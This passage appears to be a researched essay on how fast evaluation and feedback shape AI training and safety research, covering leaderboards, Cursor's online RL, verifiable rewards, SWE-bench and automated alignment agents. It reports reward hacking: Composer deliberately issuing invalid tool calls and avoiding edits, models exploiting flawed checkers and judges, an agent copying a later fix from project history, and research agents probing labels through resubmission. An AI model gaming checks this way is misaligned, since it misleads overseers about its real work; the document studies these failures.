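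In March 2026, Arena also began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two models, and in May it began counting the results. Arena reported that this meaningfully increased the number of votes each day, so ratings settle sooner. Voters in these battles showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

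Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, relies partly on what people and models do instead of on votes. Such measures can also have serious flaws. One signal counted how many turns a model took to recover after a failed computer command. It ignored sessions without failures, so a model that never made a mistake got no credit. Anyone optimizing for that signal would have had a reason to prefer a model that made mistakes and fixed them quickly. In October 2026, Arena replaced it with a measure of failures per command, and a language-model judge now decides what counts as a failure.

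### Retraining on users' behaviour within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, has gone much further in shortening the wait for human feedback. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train on these choices. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

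expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version to users and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

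This is the clearest case in which turnaround time determined whether a company could use a training method. The algorithm that Jackson and colleagues used needs feedback on answers from the current version of the model. After each update, the old feedback no longer applies, so the company has to collect feedback from users on the new version before it can take another step. A hundred steps would take more than a year and a half with a six-day wait for feedback, but they take little more than a week with a two-hour wait.

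By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In that time, they collect billions of tokens of interactions, update the model and run automatic tests to catch anything that got worse. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

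Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in the reward during training. At first, the team discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so it began issuing invalid commands deliberately on difficult tasks to avoid a penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

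Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to get away with, because people who want to finish their work will object. Their own examples only partly support this. Real people were using Composer in both cases, but the reward left out the relevant part of their experience. The team caught the second flaw by monitoring how often the model edited code, not because the reward went down.

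Like Cursor, Cognition says that feedback from its product, the coding tool Windsurf, directly drives its training runs. It builds a reward for individual examples as a proxy for an overall measure of user behaviour, so that training can optimise for that measure.

These cases suggest that using human feedback gives little protection against over-optimization once the feedback is fast and plentiful enough to train on. Speed and volume matter more here than who does the judging, because they determine how hard a developer can optimize for a measure. But the choice of judge and question still determines what the model learns to do. OpenAI's thumbs ratings rewarded answers that felt good immediately, while Cursor's check on whether an edit remains in the code rewards something closer to useful work. Both companies described their own systems, and Cursor had a product to promote, so its account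 probably includes fewer failures than an outside study would find.

The five-hour cycle also depends on short tasks. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because people would be judging finished work instead of a single edit.

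## Automatic checks of correctness and the methods built on them

In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is right, so a developer doesn't need feedback from users. Cursor, by contrast, needed hundreds of millions of requests a day to collect human feedback fast enough for reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 paper named training with automatic checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in late 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek popularised it a few months later with its reasoning model R1. Developers often use the same kind of check to reward the model during training and to score the finished model, so a flaw in the check can distort both training and evaluation.

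### One training step

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the usual procedure, which relies on an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs each program against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO then works out how each answer did relative to its group:

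advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO also limits the size of each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, such as a fifth, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

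This procedure needs no human labels or reward model, and many researchers assumed that a model could not easily cheat it. Gupta and Joshi found that checkers make many mistakes. In one audit, four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of answers that were correct but written differently from the key, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

The harm from such mistakes depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger them. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still reached 72% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write "python", and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6%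 under a sound checker. Random noise and a judge's length bias differ in the same way, but here a training algorithm does the optimising. It receives thousands of verdicts and finds the flaw without anyone looking for it.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei argued that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying a solution. He listed five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, anyone can check a solution within a few seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. The second condition is turnaround time and the third is capacity. Price is not on the list, although checking many solutions at once would be hard if each check were expensive.

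Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to check. He adds that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed those conditions. But that makes the record a poor test of the law, because tasks that are slow to check rarely got a benchmark that could show whether AI was improving at them.

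This kind of training requires fast evaluation because, as at Cursor, each step needs feedback on answers from the current model. However, speed cannot explain why developers moved from reward models to automatic checks, since a reward model also scores an answer almost immediately. The checks better met Wei's first and fourth conditions, which are agreement about what is right and a close link to quality. Gupta and Joshi report that DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards because it considered them harder to exploit.

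Fast checks existed for years before the shift, so something else must have changed too, likely the strength of base models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved copies of AI2's OLMo 2 model from different points in its original training and gave each the same reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic problems. The early copies barely improved even when the rewards were correct. Two copies that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The check was equally fast for both, so the difference came from what each copy had already learned.

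The gains can also be real. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated random calculations that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with a reward for accuracy. The trained model's typical score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Results like this gave developers good reason to adopt the method whatever its turnaround time, though they could not have obtained them without a fast check. Under the same training, Llama 3.1 8B never beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, which again suggests that the starting model matters.

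### Spurious rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) document the clearest case of a fast benchmark misleading research on training methods. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
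| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the LaTeX command for a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they contain no information about mathematics. A researcher who tested a new reward on this model and saw a gain of 20 points would naturally have concluded that it worked, although random rewards did slightly better.

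The effect mostly disappeared when Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same rewards. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. The Llama and OLMo models hardly improved with random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Correct rewards also clearly outperformed the others on the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

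Some published methods followed the same pattern. Shao and colleagues re-tested two of them. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve others. The methods may still be useful, but the original results on Qwen could not establish how widely they work.

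### Why random rewards helped

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of often writing Python code while reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers and got 61% of these right, compared with at most 35% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training.

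The researchers suspected that clipping caused the change. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall by a fifth but cannot rise by a fifth, because that would take it above 1. Clipping therefore cancels some of the random updates that lower the token's probability but none of those that raise it, so on average the token becomes more likely. If the model already tends towards a useful habit, this strengthens the tendency. When the researchers turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

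Wu and colleagues blamed contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions were in the model's original training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, both scored zero. When models were trained on the random calculations, random rewards did not reliably improve them. Lambert, one of the researchers on *Spurious Rewards*, has come to agree, and said in a 2026 lecture that only contamination could explain the result. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards shifts the model towards retrieving stored answers.

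That conclusion is too strong in light of newer experiments. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They calculated that the clipping effect is too weak to teach a model anything by itself. Their explanation is that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce a mistake.

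Mao and colleagues then found gains on synthetic problems, which the model cannot have memorised. They also trained an earlier and a later copy of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, so neither copy's own mistakes could affect what was rewarded. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one 2.9. On another set of answers, the later copy gained only 4.5 points on average, but in one run it went from 13.5% to 80%. Results varied so much between runs that Wu and colleagues could easily have seen unstable training where Mao and colleagues saw an occasional large success.

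Part of the gain may not have been an improvement in mathematics. Wu and colleagues noticed that Qwen's base models score much worse when questions are put in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original study, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies, which matter because almost any training will look effective if the starting score is too low.

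The explanations can all be partly true, but whichever matters most, a rise on MATH-500 with a Qwen model was weak evidence for a training method. Slower evaluation would not have helped, because a mathematician marking the answers by hand would also have given memorised answers full marks. The controls that exposed the problem (random rewards, other model families and fresh questions) are also automatic, and researchers could have run them from the start with a few more training runs.

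Researchers still rely heavily on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, though some also tested other model families. *Spurious Rewards* still recommends, in its revised summary from February 2026, that researchers validate their methods on diverse models.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software is the best field for comparing a fast check with slow expert review, because open-source projects use both. Automated tests check whether a change works, and then a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to accept it.

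METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, first compared test results with human review in August 2025. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none ready to use, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly do what the task asked. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks. The agent had therefore done useful work, but less than the test results suggested.

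The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software problems that scores a patch by running tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores based on maintainer approval were on average 24 points lower than their test scores.

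METR also converted both kinds of verdict into a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
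| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but level with the oldest model according to the maintainers. METR warns that only the overall gap in these estimates is reliable, because most of the tasks are similar in length. But it also found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models', so at least some of the difference in ranking is probably real. A developer who used test results to choose between two models or training methods would have missed this weakness.

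Maintainers rejected many patches for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests don't measure. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, which better tests could have caught. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks in which, for 28.5% of the tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them. METR found this in one of the 27 problems it checked.

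Training on automatic tests may have produced models that satisfy tests but not maintainers. METR raised this possibility in 2025, but neither study tested it because neither compared models trained in different ways. METR also warned that optimizing models for such scores might not make developers correspondingly more productive. Better instructions might fix many of the problems, according to METR, since the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Practical progress has continued despite the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. Early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, but METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that newer ones appear to speed developers up considerably.

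### Rubrics for open-ended work

An answer key can't score a medical consultation or an essay, so researchers have tried to extend RLVR to such work with rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria, for example that an answer about chest pain should tell the patient when to call an ambulance. A language-model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward depends on how many it meets. People can take as long as they need to write the criteria, and the judge then applies them in seconds.

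The studies Gupta and Joshi review suggest this helps but brings back the problems of language-model judges. A weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones, as measured by a panel of stronger models. As training went on, the model exploited the judge's errors more. Among the medical criteria for which it newly received credit, the share it did not really meet grew from 39% to 65%.

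A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, on 78.4% of prompts, other judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred those from the model before training. The stronger judge had applied the criteria properly, but meeting them had not made the answers better overall. A more accurate judge cannot correct for something important missing from a rubric, but better criteria can. Models trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without one.

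In another experiment, researchers deliberately gave judges eight different biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. A judge's accuracy on a static benchmark also did not reliably predict how useful it was for training. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better models, which fits the results of the arena experiment with nine reward models.

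Rubrics therefore meet Wei's conditions on speed and capacity, but only partly meet those on agreement and noise. They may still be a better training signal than a judge's overall impression, because a developer can read the criteria and see which one the model is exploiting.

### When automatic evaluation is slow

While researchers were making it faster to judge essays, the automatic tests for the most capable models became much slower because they require an agent to complete a long task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, collects the costs of these tests.

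| Benchmark | Tasks | Time per attempt | Cost of evaluating one agent once |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering problems | Up to 8 hours | $140–840 for computing |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | 12 hours | About $9,500 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | About $5,500 |

AlpacaEval takes minutes and costs under $10, whereas MLE-Bench takes a day even if a developer has enough processors to run all 75 competitions at once. More money can't shorten that without changing the test. Human voters on Arena can now give a new model its first rating in as little as about a day, so automatic evaluation is no longer clearly faster for work of this kind.

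The costs multiply when researchers compare methods. Testing six models three times each on MLE-Bench would cost nearly $100,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once, and doing this eight times would cost about $320,000. Repetition matters because agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks in a single run may succeed on only 25% of tasks eight times in a row. The estimate of over $100,000 for a full modern suite, which Lambert credits to Florian Brand, is therefore plausible even for a single model.

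Agents also find new ways to pass these tests without doing the work. Lambert mentions an open model that, in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts, searched the project's history for the later change that fixed the problem. Developers can prevent this by restricting what the agent can reach, or by having a second model monitor it, which adds to the cost. Tests also become less useful as they age. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped recommending it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because of growing contamination.

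Researchers have mainly responded by running less of each test, which works well on older benchmarks. They reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about two points, and cut the computing needed for another large collection of benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. But the scores of many training methods differ by two points or less, so some teams use the small version to eliminate weak candidates and then test the best ones thoroughly.

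Agent benchmarks shrink much less. The best method so far keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts have solved, which cuts the number of tasks by a factor of two to 3.5. Each remaining task takes as long as before, so a developer who already runs the tasks in parallel saves money but hardly any time.

Other shortcuts change what the test measures. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that grades an agent's code without running it, which cuts the cost to about $4,200 but no longer tests whether the code reproduces the paper's results. Short time limits also change what is measured, because they penalise agents that are slow but capable. When researchers allowed three to five times longer on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.2's score rose by 6 to 15 points. A team that sets short limits to get its results sooner will therefore favour training methods that make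 agents quick over methods that make them succeed given more time.

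## Safety research and the speed of its feedback

Short time limits matter even more in safety research, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only after days of work or months of use. Researchers who try to make models honest and resistant to misuse still start with much shorter tests, and some have explained why. In 2026, AI agents began to do part of this research, and they depend on quick scores even more than human researchers do.

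### Results by the next morning

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, weighs the qualities that make a strong collaborator. He gives 70% of the weight to "getting ideas to work quickly", as Hughes and Perez note in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, with 45% for speed of implementation and 25% for skill at making things work. Driving the project's direction gets 20%. The weights apply to people who run experiments on language models with Perez, and they exclude interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. He also calls project selection important but "orthogonal" to his advice, so the 70% is not a rule for deciding what to study.

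Perez recommends running an experiment overnight, reading the results in the morning and preparing the next one during the day. He suggests keeping frequently run experiments to about 16 hours at most and cutting large test sets to 1,000 or even 300 examples. With 300 examples, a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost six points, so researchers will detect only large effects.

He also tries techniques in a fixed order, starting with prompts. Reinforcement learning, including RLHF, is "generally a last resort" because its experiments take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code. Experiment time therefore affects which methods he tries, but so do computing power and code complexity.

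Feedback speed also affects which projects Perez chooses. In an interview on that subject, he called an experiment loop of more than a day "pretty rough". He considers a loop of over a week, or a month of preparation before the first experiment, a red flag. He makes exceptions for very good ideas and gives the example of RLHF, which may have taken OpenAI's team many months of work to get started.

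For one of his own projects, Perez wanted questions that would reveal whether models say they seek power. The labelling company Surge was writing them with a turnaround of about a week, which he found too slow. He spent a weekend getting language models to write the questions instead, and ended up with hundreds of evaluations. The complaint he describes is about pace and the difficulty of briefing the writers, not price, so this is one of the clearer cases of someone choosing a method because it was fast.

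The main defence of this approach is that quick tests let researchers discard bad ideas early, for example after a day's work. Hughes and Perez call such work "de-risk mode" and say that Perez spends 75% of his time in it. He first tested many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting around a model's refusals, with about 50 lines of code. Researchers can then test the surviving ideas in longer, more careful experiments. Anthropic's Alignment Science team also starts most of its experiments with quick tests.

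A commenter on the interview objected that Perez starts from whatever seems quick and easy and whatever other people are discussing, and that this produces mediocre projects somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that they probably disagreed about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. He had said in the interview that his approach suits some work badly, such as deciding which dangerous behaviour to demonstrate in a deliberately flawed model. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about that question, which helped lead to their "sleeper agents" study of hidden behaviour that survives safety training.

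These are the habits of a few researchers, though influential ones. Neither Perez nor Hughes lists slow projects that people passed over, so their accounts can't show whether the field has neglected them.

### What quick safety scores measure

Researchers who want results overnight need automatic scores, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the available ones measure safety at all. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variance between models as possible, about 71%. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

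Ren and colleagues counted MT-Bench as an alignment benchmark, but it had a 79% correlation with capability, higher than the 68% average correlation between two capability benchmarks. A company could therefore build a larger model, get a better alignment score and advertise it as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The summary *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reports that around half of the safety benchmarks studied correlated highly with capability, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed attacks. Tests of social bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had fairly low correlations. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

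Slower scores have this problem too. Chatbot Arena's ratings had a 62% correlation with capability, presumably because human voters also prefer competent assistants.

A reader of the summary reasonably objected that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlation could reflect the history of the field more than the content of the benchmark. One of the researchers agreed that the figures depend on the models chosen and do not show a cause, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models will not solve. Because the figures compare different models, they also do not show that a training method which raises one model's MT-Bench score does so by making that model more capable.

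Later work supports the reader's caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for agents. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of an agent's actions. The share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. Another R-Judge measure, which also counts the unsafe records, correlated at 0.71.

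Wang and colleagues also found that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 on R-Judge's headline score. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm among 18 models and the worst score for recognising harmless records on R-Judge. A developer choosing between training methods could easily make a different choice depending on which of these scores they used.

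Making such tests faster does not correct these faults, because a shorter test that reproduces the full test's results also reproduces its errors. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) studies how to shorten safety benchmarks by selecting a subset of questions or adapting the test to each model. The benchmarks in its sample range from 100 to more than 11,000 questions.

### Research that a test can settle

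In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith divides the work by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to make a "number go up", for example by reducing how often a model flatters users. A second kind resembles normal science. Its results need interpretation, but researchers can test the predictions that follow from each interpretation. A third kind is conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might deceive its developers or judging an overall safety strategy. People have to rely on this research before they can test it in these ways, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record in fields that work this way, such as philosophy and politics.

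Evaluation helps automate research because developers can train an AI system on the results and see whether its work is improving. Carlsmith therefore expects research with experimental feedback or formal proofs to be easier to automate safely than conceptual research. Wei's argument about verification in mathematics and code is similar, but Carlsmith divides research by whether a test exists, not by how long the test takes, so a year-long experiment still counts as empirical.

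An agent that learns by trial and error needs many results, so it matters how quickly each one arrives. In empirical research, short experiments are therefore the easiest to hand over to an agent. Two studies from 2026 are consistent with this.

### Agents that hill-climb safety scores

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model labels the training data for a larger one, and the agents look for a way to train the larger model well despite the small model's mistakes. The score is

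share of gap recovered = (result − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. But when one of their best ideas was applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

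The researchers chose small models partly so that each training run would take less than two hours. They report that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on these models but might work on more capable ones. If so, the quick set-up selected against a family of methods. The main weakness in the case for quick tests is that a good idea can fail in a small-scale experiment.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some worked out the correct label by changing a single answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten in hundreds of hours, because under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully.

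In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Teams of five agents proposed training methods for small open models, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method closed on each of three to five public benchmarks, then took the geometric mean as its score. A method that closed 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, which discourages agents from improving on only one benchmark.

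| Measure | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | The agents optimised this score | Rose for all ten behaviours |
| A hidden benchmark | Choosing among the leading methods | Top method beat the untrained model on all ten |
| Petri, over one, three and five turns | Final test | Better than the untrained model in almost every case |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Final test | Improvements persisted |

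Petri is an automated audit that stages adversarial scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. Its results are good evidence that the agents did more than fit the benchmarks. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, much as the persona data in Tülu 3 raised one benchmark score but not a closely related one.

After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Quick feedback was the agents' main advantage, and they used it to try about 150 methods for each behaviour. Because the scores are noisy, the best of so many is also partly due to luck. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of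 these attempts resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score.

### Signs of steering

The agents' choices are rare evidence of how scores affect which methods get used. For jailbreaks and for failing to admit uncertainty, the agents switched from fine-tuning on examples to preference optimisation once it scored better. Precedent also mattered on power seeking, where 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the literature the agents had read.

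In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, as measured by Petri. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or little more than an hour each, including training. The best scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. To keep iteration "cheap and fast", the researchers let the agent create training data but not invent training methods. The need for quick results clearly narrowed what the agent could discover, although cost was again part of the reason.

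Whether slower evaluation would have favoured different methods is harder to establish. In one comparison, the researchers had agents propose more novel methods for reducing power seeking and sycophancy. These scored at least as well as the usual methods on the benchmarks, but on Petri the novel method was much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. A team looking only at the benchmarks could therefore have picked the worse method for sycophancy. But the comparison had only one extra run for each behaviour, and Petri is itself automatic and quick enough for hill-climbing. Even where Petri and the benchmarks agree, both could miss problems that a human would notice.

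### Whether the easy part helps with the rest

If agents speed up only the research that can be scored, the rest could fall further behind. Carlsmith hopes automated researchers will instead help the rest by running huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate AI work, including ways for people to check it with AI assistance and ways to inspect a model's internal reasoning. Better evaluation would make it safer to automate conceptual research too. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder in fields like philosophy, where nobody can look up the right answer, and that they might show that even the best oversight methods are limited.

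Another reason for hope, according to Wen and colleagues, is that handing over well-specified problems frees people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. This depends on how laboratories use the time they save, which neither of the 2026 studies measures.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that capability research has tight feedback loops because developers can measure what they want. Safety researchers cannot release a powerful model to find out whether it does serious harm, so they must rely on proxies and judge what the results mean. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

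Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly finding a model safe. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on the same flawed test. Agents with the same training could quickly produce many studies with the same flaw, and the volume would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

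In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups the choice of what to measure with conceptual research because neither has a reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks people should put more effort into specifying better targets, since experimental work will probably be automated first. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck to move from carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic, which builds and uses automated researchers, still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

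Some researchers are trying to score research judgement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model to plan the best first experiment for a research proposal. Claude Opus 4.5, prompted to act as an expert, scores each plan from 0 to 100, where 50 is the level of a median alignment researcher. This gives quick feedback on research taste, but it uses a language-model judge in place of the missing test, and the judge's taste is just as hard to check.

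So far the results support a modest version of Carlsmith's hope. Automated experiments produced useful knowledge about evaluation, namely Chen and colleagues' finding that a single benchmark misleads agents and the tricks Wen and colleagues discovered. But people still chose the problems, built the tests and interpreted the failures. The studies report no comparable success in conceptual research, which one would also expect if the gap were widening.

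### Failures that take longer to appear

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best on failures that show up quickly. Harder failures may emerge only after an agent has worked for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs. They worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a developer could find out only by doing that training.

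Testing for rare failures takes many conversations but need not take long. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations. That is expensive, but a company with enough capacity can run them all at once.

There is no similar shortcut for measuring effects on users. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety arises from how systems, users and their circumstances interact, which a fixed set of questions cannot fully capture. It may take months to learn whether an assistant makes someone more dependent on it or slowly reinforces a false belief. For its withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI relied on first reactions, which come much sooner. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a three-month study of one version would usually have ended after the next had replaced it, too late to influence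 the choice between them.

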